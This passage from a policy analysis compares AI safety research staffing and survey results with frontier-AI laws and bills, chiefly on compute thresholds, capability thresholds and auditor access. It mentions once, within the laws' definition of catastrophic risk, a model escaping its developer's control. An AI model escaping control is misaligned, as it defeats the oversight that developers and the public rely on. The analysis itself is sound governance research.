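Six of the survey's ten highest-ranked areas involve better tests for dangerous capabilities, and a fairly large group of respondents rated evaluation methods with unusual consistency. Any law that uses capability thresholds will need these tests, and technical researchers already see this work as theirs. Such a law also needs a score at which a legal duty should begin, but the survey had no item on choosing it.

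The exact order of the areas means little, because only three people rated the importance of the top one, and all three gave it a 5. If one had answered 3, the area would have dropped to sixth place. O'Brien and colleagues recommend reading the results as directional.

The survey excluded governance to keep its focus technical. It included auditing because auditing also needs technical tools, such as software that gives an auditor secure access to sensitive data. But so few respondents rated auditing that it had to be dropped, along with the other three areas under accountability. Of the 43 respondents who described their background, 84% named machine learning or computer science as their main expertise, and three people (7%) named public policy.

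There seem to be so few ratings less because specialists are scarce than because the survey didn't interest researchers outside mainstream AI safety. Every area under fairness, ethics and privacy dropped out as well, and plenty of people work on those. A shortage of invitations is probably not the reason either, since O'Brien and colleagues spread them roughly evenly across the categories and wrote to another 45 people when some categories drew few replies. The lack of interest would be a small sign of the divide, since a survey meant to guide funders ended up with no usable ratings for auditing.

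The survey didn't ask how much work each area already receives, so a high score doesn't mean that an area is neglected. The statement about an extra $10 million comes closest to measuring neglect, because extra money should achieve less in a crowded area. But an area can also score low because it is hard or expensive to work on.

*Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (Delaney, Guest and Williams, 2024), an earlier IAPS review of what AI companies publish, found fewer than a hundred relevant papers. One reader replied that researchers elsewhere might have published as many on unlearning alone (removing specific knowledge from a trained model), and another comment was that counting papers is a poor strategy anyway. The second objection is especially strong for thresholds and access, because a company's staff may do a lot of work on both while writing a safety framework or negotiating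 with an evaluator, without publishing any of it as research.

### People and money

In 2025, organisations for technical AI safety research had the equivalent of about 600 full-time staff, and organisations for AI policy, governance and advocacy had about 500. The estimates for 2022 were 300 and 100. If these figures are roughly right, technical staff doubled in three years while policy staff grew fivefold, so the policy field is no longer much smaller than the technical one.

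These figures come from organisations' websites and a fair amount of guesswork. They leave out the policy staff of several large AI companies and most people in ordinary university departments. A researcher at one of the listed centres said its figure was much too low, while a researcher at another thought perhaps only a quarter of its 25 people belonged in the count.

Staffing figures group people by employer, which hides work that falls between technical and policy research. The evaluators METR and Apollo Research are on the technical list, although companies and governments use evaluations to make decisions. Britain's AI Security Institute is on both lists, with about 50 technical and 25 governance staff. An employee there who spends the week working out what a test score should mean for a regulator could be counted in either group.

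Company figures are vaguer still. In a Bloomberg opinion column, *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t*, Olson (2026) used a rough staffing estimate to suggest that the people focused on making AI safe might fit on one transatlantic flight, which would mean a few hundred people. The column compares their number with the far larger investment in making models more powerful. The estimate covers safety work in general, and a company could double its safety staff without assigning anyone to define an auditor's access.

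O'Brien and colleagues report that the foundation Open Philanthropy had given $25 million in grants for benchmarks that test AI agents on realistic tasks, and planned to spend $40 million across 21 areas of technical safety. But five of the 31 survey respondents who favoured work on anticipating dangerous capabilities wrote that the main obstacle was a lack of money for top talent. These sums don't measure what funders spend on deciding which test result should have legal consequences.

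Leaders of organisations in the field mostly want more policy work. In a February 2026 survey, 59 leaders and prominent thinkers on catastrophic AI risk could each name up to three of 14 sub-fields that most needed significantly more resources. The most common choices were advocacy, policy and governance, corporate advocacy, and relations between China and the United States, while only 15% chose technical safety research. All the respondents were attending the same invitation-only summit, and critics objected that the guests came disproportionately from one circle of like-minded people.

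Even if the sample is representative, this result is weak evidence about the problems between the fields, because "policy and governance" could mean lobbying for a law or working out its definitions. In papers written for the summit, attendees broadly agreed that companies' voluntary commitments need independent oversight, and someone would have to decide what access the overseers get. They also agreed that the field is short of talent rather than money. Training programmes may not fix that shortage for work between the fields. Technical research fellowships should produce 2,000 to 2,500 graduates in 2026, compared with perhaps several hundred from governance fellowships, and employers reportedly have trouble finding people who know both fields.

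### Growth since 2024

The surrounding research has grown quickly, which counts against any claim of neglect. AI safety papers made up 0.3% of papers accepted at ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS in 2019, 4.2% in 2024 and 8.3% in 2026. Most authors now come from outside dedicated safety organisations. Five of the nine safety papers in 2019 had a known connection to such an organisation or to a funder of AI safety, compared with 150 of 954 in 2026, so a headcount of safety organisations covers a shrinking share of the field.

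Institutions that combine research with public decisions have grown too. METR, Apollo Research and the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) were all founded in 2023, and by 2025 they had about 100 technical staff together. The European AI Office, which opened in 2024, had about 50 people working on governance. UK AISI's *UKAISI at NeurIPS 2025* (2025) announced ten papers at the conference and a full-day workshop with the EvalEval Coalition, a group that works on evaluation. Most of this work is still research on models, including how well safeguards prevent misuse.

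GovAI's *Annual Report 2025* describes work closer to the auditing problem. GovAI researchers studied how an independent reviewer could check whether a frontier company follows its own safety framework, a legal and institutional question that depends on what the reviewer can see. Contact between technical and policy researchers is also becoming routine in some places, beyond the workshops on technical AI governance. AI Safety Tracker's *Upcoming AI safety events* lists a technical AI safety conference in Oxford in May 2026, the third in its series, with a governance institute as one of the two organisers.

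Some people do work between the fields, and the evidence of a divide is weaker than it appears from the headline figures. Whether too few people work there is still an open question, because the number needed depends on the problem. Fifty people might be plenty for defining training compute but far too few for turning evaluations into legal thresholds.

### The missing count

A study of how neglected the three problems are would need to count staff time and spending on each one separately, with narrow rules for classifying the work. For example, someone who writes questions for a biology test would count under evaluation, and someone who works out which score should trigger a safeguard would count under thresholds. Two people could classify every job and grant independently and publish how often they agreed. They would have to look beyond machine-learning papers to law journals, standards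 committees, regulators and companies' policy teams.

Anyone counting the people who work on a problem would certainly miss some, but could estimate how many by comparing lists. Suppose that a search of publications finds 60 people who work on auditors' access, a search of grants finds 40, and 20 are on both lists. Half of the people in the grant records also appear in the publications, so the publications probably cover about half of everyone, which would make the total about 120. This assumes that being on one list doesn't make a person more likely to be on the other. Well-known researchers are probably more likely to be on both, which would make the true total higher.

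The study would need a comparison group to test whether the split between the fields causes the shortage of people. The group would consist of problems that are about as important and difficult, and depend as much on company data, but fall within one field. If several times as many people worked on those problems, the split would be a likely explanation. If those problems were equally short of people, company secrecy or a general lack of funding would be a better explanation.

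## What laws and draft laws specify and what they leave open

Legal texts offer another way to look for neglected problems. Legislators who regulate frontier models have to write something wherever the law needs a threshold, a definition or a right of access. When they write "appropriate" or "reasonable" instead of a number, someone else must work out what the word requires. Readers can check whether the law assigns that work to anyone.

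### Rules that depended on missing methods

*Position* (Reuel, Soder and colleagues, 2024), the paper that led to the grid of open problems in technical AI governance, made an early comparison between policy documents and the research of the time. It covered five documents: the EU's AI Act, the American Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights (which never had legal force), President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, and two Chinese regulations, one on recommendation algorithms and one on deepfakes and other synthetic content. For the comparison, it picked out passages that call for something technical and sorted them under data, compute, models and output.

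Several provisions depended on methods that nobody had. The AI Act requires developers of the most capable models to evaluate them with "standardised protocols and tools reflecting the state of the art". For many kinds of risk no evaluation existed, and where one did, researchers were often unsure what it measured. The Act also requires a company to notify the European Commission when a model passes a compute threshold, but outsiders had no way to verify that a company was training a large model. Chips that would report their own computations had only been proposed. The executive order called for techniques to detect synthetic content, but content without a watermark was difficult to detect in every medium.

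Reuel and colleagues gave examples rather than counting requirements, so their paper can't show what share of the rules lacked a method. They also wanted to persuade machine-learning researchers to work on governance, which gave them a reason to choose striking cases. Still, the mismatch over training runs has lasted. President Trump revoked the executive order in January 2025, but American laws written since then still depend largely on what developers report about themselves.

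### Five texts compared

The AI Act's duties for general-purpose models began in August 2025. A month earlier, the Commission published a voluntary Code of Practice that describes how developers can meet them.

Three US states have passed similar laws. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) took effect on 1 January 2026 (DLA Piper, *California law mandates increased developer transparency for large AI models*, 2025). The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* takes effect on 1 January 2027. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) became law on 6 July 2026. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), the three share one regulatory template. Illinois went furthest by also requiring a yearly independent audit (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts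 AI Safety Law*, 2026).

The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill in the U.S. House of Representatives, would replace much of this. Its sponsors, led by the Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan, introduced it on 23 July 2026. If Congress does not pass it before the session ends in early January 2027, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

| Text | Compute trigger and size tests | Capability or risk thresholds | Access for auditors and officials | Who may change the numbers |
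|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act and Code of Practice | 10²⁵ FLOP creates a presumption of "systemic risk"; the Commission can also designate models | Developers who sign the Code define measurable risk tiers | "Appropriate" access for outside evaluators; the Commission can request access to the model, including source code | The Commission, up or down |
| California SB 53 | 10²⁶ operations; more duties above $500 million in yearly revenue | Developer defines them | No audit; the state receives risk summaries and incident reports | Legislature, with yearly advice from the Department of Technology |
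| New York RAISE Act | Same as California | Developer defines them and describes them "in detail" | No audit; a new state office receives summaries and reports | Legislature; the office can recommend changes |
| Illinois SB 315 | Same as California | Developer defines them | From 2028, a yearly auditor sees "all materials reasonably necessary" | Legislature; a state agency can recommend changes |
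| FRONTIER Act (bill) | 10²⁶ operations; two higher tiers by revenue and AI spending | Developer defines them, subject to federal minimum requirements and outside assessment | Auditors and licensed assessors see records, staff and systems | An Under Secretary of Commerce, upwards only |

The laws and draft laws are most precise about amounts of money and computing power. They all leave the developer to choose the level of ability at which a model counts as dangerous, and none lists which parts of a model an auditor may inspect.

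### What counts towards the compute trigger

All four American texts count the computing operations used in the original training run and in later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and other significant modifications. They count integer as well as floating-point operations, so a developer can't stay below the threshold by switching to integer arithmetic.

The laws do not settle whether the computation used to generate synthetic training data counts toward a model's total. The AI Act's recitals, the introductory passages that guide its interpretation, list synthetic data generation among the activities that count as training. The imaginary model described earlier, which reached 1.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP only when the developer included the computation an older model used to write its training text, would therefore probably exceed the European trigger. The American definitions do not mention generating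 data, so a developer that used 9 × 10²⁵ operations to train a model and 2 × 10²⁵ to generate its training text could argue that the model was below 10²⁶.

Under the FRONTIER Act, a government emergency order against a model would normally also cover any later model trained "in substantial part" on that model's outputs. The Act's definition of a frontier model does not include that language. Perhaps the definition was meant to rely on a count that is easy to make, or perhaps nobody raised the issue.

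The trigger could also become less useful over time, because the bill would let the Under Secretary raise it but not lower it. The Under Secretary would have to review it at least every two years and aim to cover the models that present catastrophic risk, taking into account advances in algorithms. Suppose that every year, better algorithms halve the computing power needed for a given ability. A model that takes 1.6 × 10²⁶ operations today would take 4 × 10²⁵ in two years. It would be just as capable, but the law would no longer cover it unless Congress lowered the trigger.

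There is a reasonable case for this limit. Cheaper hardware will let more companies pass the 10²⁶ threshold, and an agency that can only raise the threshold cannot extend its own reach. How well computing power identifies dangerous models is a separate, empirical question. If it identifies them poorly, the states could not easily compensate, because the bill would bar them from imposing their own duties on developers in the areas it covers. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* names the California, New York and Illinois laws as targets of that clause.

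California requires its Department of Technology to recommend each year whether to update the definitions of a frontier model and its developer. The department must consider whether a company can tell before training that the law will apply, how simple the test is, and whether outsiders can verify the result. Doing this well requires both engineers and lawyers, so California has at least assigned an agency one of the problems that fall between technical and policy research.

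### How likely a catastrophe has to be

The American texts define catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable and material risk" that a frontier model will materially contribute, in a single incident, to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people or to more than $1 billion in property damage. The incident must involve one of a few kinds of behaviour, such as help with a biological weapon, an unsupervised cyberattack, or escape from the developer's control.

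The law sets a numerical threshold for the harm but not for its probability. Suppose a developer estimates a 1 in 10,000 chance that its model will contribute to an attack that kills 5,000 people. The attack is clearly large enough to meet the harm threshold, but the law doesn't specify whether that chance is "material".

The three state laws require developers to publish a framework that describes the thresholds they use to decide whether a model has dangerous capabilities. California can fine a large developer up to $1 million per violation for breaking its own framework. The law sets no minimum level of strictness, so a company that writes "we will add safeguards if the model scores above 60%" takes on more legal risk than one that promises to "consider the results carefully". A company can revise its framework if it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days.

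New York's experience shows how hard it is to fix vagueness by redrafting. When Governor Kathy Hochul signed the first version of the RAISE Act in December 2025, she complained that it would impose broad duties "without adequate specificity", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). The amendments she signed in March 2026 brought the law into line with California's, but large developers in New York still set their own capability thresholds.

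The European Code of Practice requires a developer to define measurable tiers of model capability for each of the main systemic risks, including at least one tier that the model has not yet reached. For hacking, a developer might set one tier at finding known weaknesses in test software and a higher one at breaking into a well-defended network without help. The developer must also estimate when it will have a model that exceeds the highest tier any of its models has reached. It can give a range of dates or a probability distribution, and it must explain its assumptions.

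These forecasts are useful because officials can later compare them with what happened. A company that repeatedly expects to reach a tier in two years and gets there in six months probably doesn't understand its own models well enough to plan safeguards. But the company still chooses the tiers and makes the initial judgement that the remaining risk is acceptable.

### A test that weighs benefits against risk

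The sponsors of the FRONTIER Act tried to define acceptable risk in the bill itself. Its central phrase is "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation", which means enough mitigation to ensure that a model's anticipated benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, given the probability and size of both. If B is the expected benefit, p the probability of a catastrophe and H the harm it would do, a simple version of the test is

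B > pH.

Suppose a model will bring $20 billion in benefits and might cause a catastrophe that costs $1 trillion. It would pass a cost-benefit test as long as the chance of catastrophe is below 2%. Many people would think that far too high, and a model with larger benefits would be allowed an even higher risk.

The test also compares totals, which is a poor way to decide whether to add a safeguard. If the chance of catastrophe is 1%, the expected harm is $10 billion and the model passes. A $10 million safeguard that halved that chance would prevent $5 billion in expected harm, five hundred times its cost, but on a literal reading the developer would not need it. A rule that required every safeguard whose expected benefit exceeded its cost would require this one. Regulators could perhaps write something closer to that rule into the minimum requirements for frameworks, which they must issue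 within 180 days of the bill becoming law.

An assessor applying the test would need to put deaths and economic benefits on one scale, decide whose benefits count, and estimate p. The drafters have chosen a form for the value judgement, which the states have not done, but they have not specified how much money a life should count for.

### Auditors and independent verification organisations

The bill has a basic level of duties for anyone who trains a frontier model, including transparency reports and incident reports, and two higher tiers. The tests for these cover the previous 36 months:

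- A large frontier developer has more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI development spending. It must publish a safety framework and hire an independent auditor every year.
- A very large frontier developer has more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI development spending. It must also hire an independent verification organisation (IVO), a private body with a federal licence, which reports at least every six months.

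Scott Franklin, one of the sponsors, said in *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, 2026) that the bill focuses on a handful of companies. Its spending tests cover a somewhat different group of companies from the states' revenue test. A company that sold $100 million of services over three years while spending $2 billion on AI would be large under the bill but not under state law. A start-up that spent $5 billion of its investors' money and had only $40 million in revenue would be large under neither, although its model could be as dangerous as any other company's.

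The yearly audit checks whether a developer has followed its own framework, so a company with weak thresholds could still receive an excellent report. The IVO would assess whether the framework and safeguards are good enough to achieve "acceptable levels" of mitigation, but only very large developers would undergo this outside assessment.

An IVO would have a right to "unredacted materials, records, personnel, systems" and any other information reasonably necessary for its work. The developer could impose security rules only if they were reasonable and narrowly tailored to protect trade secrets and confidential business information, and the IVO would have to report any important limit on its access. The yearly auditor would have similar rights, but the developer could restrict note-taking and copying and require the auditor to work on site. Illinois allows the same restrictions. Its text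 mentions "materials" but not systems or staff, so an Illinois auditor who wanted to test a model would have to argue that "materials" includes models.

Even the IVO's broad right does not settle how much the IVO can access, because "systems" could mean a chat window or the weights and the tools to work on them. The bill is more specific in the clause that limits state laws, which lists access to "an AI model, model weights, training data, source code, evaluation results", but it does not use that list where it grants access to an IVO. Trahan's office describes the IVO's access as available "at any time", which is stronger than the bill's "timely access upon request".

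IVOs would supply much of the detail. To get a licence, an applicant would submit the benchmarks, metrics and methods it planned to use, and the Under Secretary would have to find every element of the plan adequate, with advice from expert panels if needed. An IVO could lose its licence if its methods became obsolete or if models it had verified turned out to lack acceptable safeguards. But it would be immune from lawsuits over catastrophes, except for death or serious injury caused by wilful misconduct. The threat of losing its licence would therefore be its main incentive to choose demanding tests.

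The AI Act lets the European Commission evaluate a general-purpose model itself when a developer's documents are not enough to check compliance, or to investigate systemic risks. The Commission can appoint independent experts and request access through an interface or "further appropriate technical means and tools, including source code". Under the Act's timetable, these powers began on 2 August 2026. Researchers have only recently begun to propose what "appropriate" access should mean in practice, for the Commission or for the outside evaluators in the Code.

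### Emergency powers

The FRONTIER Act would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend a model that presents an "imminent catastrophic risk". A provisional order could last up to 45 days, and a final order 90 days, with renewals. The bill defines an imminent catastrophic risk as a "present or impending" one. Read literally, that could cover any model that carries a catastrophic risk today, though a court would probably read "imminent" more narrowly. If the Secretary has published methods for judging such risks, a technical assessment must accompany the finding behind a final order, but the bill does not require the Secretary to publish those methods.

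### Unfinished work or deliberate flexibility

Drafters clearly left some of these details open on purpose. The California Legislature wrote in its findings that models from smaller companies may become dangerous and that it may then need to pass another law. The Commission's power to amend the European trigger and the federal bill's regular reviews also show that drafters expected their numbers to go out of date. In New York, the office that administers the RAISE Act can make rules to implement it, according to IRMI's *The New York Responsible Artificial Intelligence Safety and Education (RAISE)*. Product safety laws normally leave details to regulators and standards bodies.

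Other gaps look more like unfinished technical work. An earlier version of SB 53 required yearly audits, but only from 2030, because the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee wanted to give a "nascent industry of AI auditors" time to grow. The final law requires no audits. Dropping them may have been a political compromise, but the original delay was an admission that the state could not yet count on having enough auditors.

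Illinois requires auditors to follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices". The FRONTIER Act repeats much of the Illinois passage but replaces "standards" with "approaches" and adds frameworks and methods. This may be because its drafters doubted there were any accepted standards for auditing frontier models.

Whether a law gives someone the duty and the power to fill a gap is a better test than guesses about its drafters' motives. Most of the texts at least require someone to review the size of the compute trigger. The state laws let the companies they regulate set the capability thresholds. Illinois requires an audit but doesn't tell any agency to define how deep auditors' access should go. The FRONTIER Act does better on both thresholds and access, since it sets a 180-day deadline for rules on frameworks and on the licensing of IVOs.

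An agency may lack the expertise to do the job a law gives it. Reuel and colleagues cite American figures from 2017 in which fewer than 1% of new AI PhDs went into government and over 65% joined companies. They also note that engineers at the Federal Aviation Administration did not fully understand the Boeing 737 Max flight-control software later implicated in two crashes, which was wrongly classed as low-risk. An Under Secretary with 180 days to write rules for IVOs could be in a similar position, and might approve whatever methods the first applicants propose.

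The gaps on thresholds and access are therefore both deliberate and unfinished. Legislators chose to delegate these questions, partly because nobody could yet answer them well. Delegating them is sensible if those who receive them have the staff and data to work on them. California's Department of Technology must deliver its first recommendations by 1 January 2027. These should show whether an agency with a clear duty will take on a question such as how to count synthetic data, or will leave the definition as it is.

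## Training records: how well computing power picks out the intended models

Anyone reviewing a legal compute threshold, in California or elsewhere, needs to know how to count the computation and which models a given threshold would cover. There are fairly good records on both. Epoch AI, a non-profit research institute, keeps a public database of more than 3,700 AI models, and several groups have used its data to estimate how many models each legal threshold covers.

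### Estimating training computation

In the usual rule of thumb, 6 × parameters × tokens, about two of the six operations go on running the text through the model and about four on working out how to adjust the parameters afterwards. Two open models fall on either side of the European trigger of 10²⁵ FLOP:

- Alibaba trained Qwen-2.5 72B, which has 72 billion parameters, on about 18 trillion tokens. That gives 6 × (7.2 × 10¹⁰) × (1.8 × 10¹³) ≈ 7.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP, which is below the line.
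- Meta trained Llama 3.1 405B, which has 405 billion parameters, on about 15.6 trillion tokens. That gives 6 × (4.05 × 10¹¹) × (1.56 × 10¹³) ≈ 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP, nearly four times the line.

The same formula reproduces an example from the European guidelines. According to PPC Land's *EU clarifies AI model thresholds in new regulatory guidelines*, the example is a model with 3.8 billion parameters, trained on 3.3 trillion tokens using 7.5 × 10²² FLOP.

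The guidelines that the European Commission (2025) issued in July also describe a method based on hardware. In its usual form, the developer multiplies the number of chips by their top speed, the running time, and the share of top speed the chips reached. Suppose 5,000 chips, each capable of 10¹⁵ operations per second, run for 60 days. At full speed they would perform 2.6 × 10²⁵ operations. At 35% of full speed, the total is 9.1 × 10²⁴, which puts the model below the 10²⁵ line, while at 40% the total is just above it. The developer can measure that share, but an outsider usually has to guess.

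Outsiders' counts of the models trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP are rough. Epoch AI's list, which runs to mid-2025, has 33 models, but only nine of the estimates have its "high-precision" label. Epoch AI estimated several of the others from the models' test scores. When it tried this method on models whose training computation it already knew, the estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average, and the estimate for Qwen-2.5 72B was 1.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP when the true figure is below 10²⁵. Epoch AI also identified 22 models that it thinks are below the threshold but can't rule out.

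Regulators can ask developers for better figures, but *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) finds that no existing regime has an independent technical way to verify them.

### Deciding what to count

*The role of compute thresholds for AI governance*, a law-journal article, reports that there is no agreed standard for which operations to count when measuring the computing power used to train a model. Most estimates cover only the final pre-training run, the long first stage in which a model learns to predict text, and leave out test runs and later fine-tuning.

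Generating training data can add substantially to the computation used to develop a model. In an extreme case, Microsoft's phi-4, writing the synthetic data took about a quarter of the pre-training computing budget, according to Epoch AI. The AI Act counts this computation, but President Biden's executive order did not. Newer practices are harder to classify. For example, Kimi K2's developer used models to generate whole practice environments, with tools, tasks and marking schemes, and no current rule clearly covers the computation this took.

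In distillation, a developer trains a small "student" model to imitate a large "teacher", so the student's abilities depend partly on the computation used to train the teacher. This raises the question of how much of that computation to count toward the student's total. If a teacher took 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP and each of its five students took 2 × 10²⁴, each student's total would be 2 × 10²⁴ under a rule that counted only its own training, 5.2 × 10²⁵ under one that added all of the teacher's, and 1.2 × 10²⁵ under one that added a fifth of the teacher's. An engineer can calculate all three totals, but choosing between them depends on the purpose of the law.

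Merged models, which developers make by combining the parameters of existing ones, have a similar problem. Suppose a base model took 7 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train, two teams each fine-tuned a copy with another 10²⁴, and someone merged the results. The total is 1.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP if each parent is counted in full, but 9 × 10²⁴, which is below the European threshold, if the shared base is counted only once.

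*Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, recommends that in such cases developers count all computation that directly contributes to updating the deployed model's parameters, unless a specific exclusion applies. The study also describes the main questions about the trigger as "difficult to answer from a purely scientific perspective", because the answers depend on the goals of the law.

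Their study was one of six from a pool of 15 outside experts that the centre brought together between September 2024 and June 2025. The pool also advised on the Commission's guidelines, so at least one government has paid engineers to work with officials on this problem. The experts still lacked data. Erben and colleagues say that DeepSeek was the only developer of reasoning models that had shared detailed information about its training, and that they relied partly on informal conversations with company employees.

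### When a modified model becomes a new one

A company that fine-tunes someone else's model could be responsible for nothing, for its own changes, or for the whole model. Under the European guidelines that settle this, the Commission assumes a significant change when the modification uses more than a third of the original model's training computation, according to the law firm Freshfields. If the modifier can't find out or estimate the original figure, the threshold is a third of 10²⁵ FLOP for a model with systemic risk and a third of 10²³ FLOP for other general-purpose models.

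A company above that threshold takes on the duties of a provider. For most models, these duties cover only the modification, but anyone who significantly modifies a systemic-risk model must meet all the systemic-risk duties, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of Guidelines for GPAI Models*. SB 1047, a California bill that the governor vetoed in 2024, instead set a fixed amount and would have treated a model as new after 3 × 10²⁵ operations of fine-tuning.

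The one-third rule is easy to apply, but a modification can use little computation and still have a large effect. DeepSeek made R1-Zero by training an existing base model with reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for correct answers. This took about a fifth as much computation as pre-training. Over 8,000 steps, the model's score on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, rose from 10% to 71%. A rule for outside modifiers would not have applied to DeepSeek, which was modifying its own model, but a change of that size is below the one-third threshold. Another of the six studies that the Joint Research Centre published proposes judging modified models by how much their behaviour has changed. That is closer to what a regulator cares about, but someone would have to test the model first.

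### Where 10²⁶ and 10²⁵ came from

President Biden's order of 30 October 2023 set the first compute threshold to take effect, at 10²⁶ operations. That December, EU legislators agreed on the AI Act, which put its threshold at 10²⁵. Epoch AI estimates that training took about 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP for OpenAI's GPT-4 and about 5 × 10²⁵ for Google's Gemini 1.0 Ultra, which was announced the same month. The American threshold was therefore about twice as high as the largest known training run, while the European one covered a few existing models.

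The American threshold fits a rationale that the news site Transformer later set out in *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril*. A regulator sets the threshold above the current generation of models, tests the next generation for dangerous abilities, and raises the threshold if it finds none. The European threshold fits a different aim, imposing duties on the most capable models already in use. Nobody had data on how much computation makes a model dangerous, so neither threshold could have been based on it.

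The first model known to use more than 10²⁶ operations in training was xAI's Grok-3, in February 2025. California adopted the same threshold later that year, when at least one model had already exceeded it.

The EU's lower threshold, which helps determine whether a model counts as general-purpose, has a clearer technical basis. The Commission set it at 10²³ FLOP, roughly the compute needed to train a model with a billion parameters on a large dataset. But the draft guidelines had set it at 10²², according to Bird & Bird's *Taking the EU AI Act to Practice*, and the Commission raised it tenfold in a single consultation.

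### How many models the lines will cover

The number of models above a fixed compute threshold can grow quickly. Developers had trained only two models with more than 10²³ FLOP in 2020, but they released over 40 in 2023, according to an older count in Epoch AI's *Tracking large scale AI models*.

Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, forecast the same process for the legal thresholds. They worked in three steps:

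1. They projected that the total computation used for AI would grow about 4.1-fold a year. This was a weighted average of two estimates, 3.4 and 6.3, and they acknowledge that the weights were subjective.
2. They assigned 40% of the total to training released models in 2025 and 2026, and 30% in 2027 and 2028.
3. They divided that share among models of different sizes according to the pattern from 2017 to 2023. In 2023, for example, models within a factor of ten of the largest took about 90% of training computation.

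Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) started instead from investment in the largest training run and the number of models released each year. These are the two sets of results:

| Forecast | Threshold | Date | Median | Range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kumar and Manning | 10²⁵ | End of 2028 | 165 | 103–306 |
| Kumar and Manning | 10²⁶ | End of 2028 | 81 | 45–148 |
| Kumar and Manning | Within tenfold of the largest run | Each year, 2025–2028 | 14–16 | 6–35 |
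| Epoch AI | 10²⁶ | Start of 2027 | About 30 | 10–80 |
| Epoch AI | 10²⁶ | Start of 2030 | 235 | 61–528 |

Kumar and Manning's ranges are 90% intervals, and Epoch AI's come from a conservative and an aggressive scenario. The two forecasts agree fairly well, but both rely on the same Epoch AI database of notable models, so their agreement is weaker support than it would be if they used separate data.

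Neither forecast gives the number of models that a law would cover. A law could cover fewer models than forecast, because some will be available only in China and the EU may not count video generators as general-purpose. It could also cover more, because Epoch AI treats DeepSeek-V3 and the R1 model built on it as one model, and a regulator might treat them as two.

The first signs from Europe fit the forecasts. In April 2026, Bertuzzi wrote in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* that tens of models were likely to pass the 10²⁵ threshold in the coming months. Experts and EU governments had urged the Commission to update the threshold, but it had not committed to doing so. It had made reviewing the threshold one of its priorities for the year, according to an internal note described in LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation*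 (2026).

### A fixed line after two years

Two trends change which models a fixed compute threshold covers. The computation used in the largest training runs has grown by a factor of five a year since 2020, according to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (updated November 2026). *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance* cites an estimate that better algorithms halve the computation needed for a given ability every nine months. That estimate is a few years old, so the current rate may differ.

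The largest training run for which Epoch AI gives a figure is that of xAI's Grok 4, at about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. At fivefold growth a year, the largest run would be 25 times that size after two years. Over the same period, better algorithms would cut the computation needed for a given ability by a factor of about 6.3 (2^(24/9)), if that requirement halves every nine months.

| | At the start | Two years later |
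|---|---|---|
| Largest training run | 5 × 10²⁶ | 1.25 × 10²⁸ |
| Computation for an ability that first took 10²⁵ | 10²⁵ | 1.6 × 10²⁴ |
| Largest run compared with a 10²⁵ line | 50 times | 1,250 times |
| Largest run compared with a 10²⁶ line | 5 times | 125 times |

After two years, the 10²⁵ FLOP threshold covers many models that are far from the frontier. It also misses new models as capable as those it was meant to cover, because training them now takes only 1.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Raising the threshold would fix the first problem but worsen the second, and lowering it would do the reverse.

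Whether the computing-power threshold should rise or fall over time depends on the purpose of the law. It should rise if officials want to examine the most advanced models because new dangers will appear there first, and fall if they want to cover every model with a certain dangerous ability. Erben and colleagues favour the first purpose and suggest using the threshold to find the 10 to 20 most advanced models, since tracking a fixed ability gets harder as algorithms improve.

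A threshold set at a tenth of the largest training run would do this automatically and, by Kumar and Manning's forecast, cover about 15 new models a year. It would be awkward as law, though, because a company's duties would depend on how much computation its competitors had used, which they often keep secret. A larger model trained in 2027 could also raise the threshold enough to exempt a model that was dangerous enough to regulate in 2026, though the older model would be no safer.

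### Reasoning training, distillation and use

When the EU drafted the AI Act, pre-training took 90–99% of a model's training computation, according to an Epoch AI article written with contributors to a Google DeepMind policy newsletter. Larger pre-training runs fairly reliably produced more capable models. Reasoning training, which teaches a model to work through problems in steps, has weakened the link between the size of the pre-training run and capability.

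The article compares OpenAI's GPT-4o with o1-high, a reasoning model from late 2024. The score rose from 48% to 77% on GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, and from 50% to 95% on the hardest level of the MATH benchmark. Epoch AI guesses that the additional training took less than 10% of GPT-4o's pre-training computation. If GPT-4o took 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP, as Epoch AI estimates, the total would have risen to at most 4.2 × 10²⁵. A regulator who saw only these totals would have expected nearly identical models.

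This is a single comparison between two models that are now old, and it has other weaknesses. It is not certain that OpenAI built o1 on GPT-4o. The o1 scores reflect longer thinking at the time of use as well as extra training. These laws regulate Google DeepMind as a developer. Both models were already above 10²⁵ operations, so the European trigger would have covered o1 anyway.

Newer data support the same conclusion. Epoch AI combines many tests into one capabilities index. The best models have gained 14 points a year on this index since the first reasoning models came out in September 2024. Models without reasoning training have gained 6 points a year. Epoch AI describes the growth of training computation since 2020 as steady, so faster growth in computation probably doesn't explain the difference.

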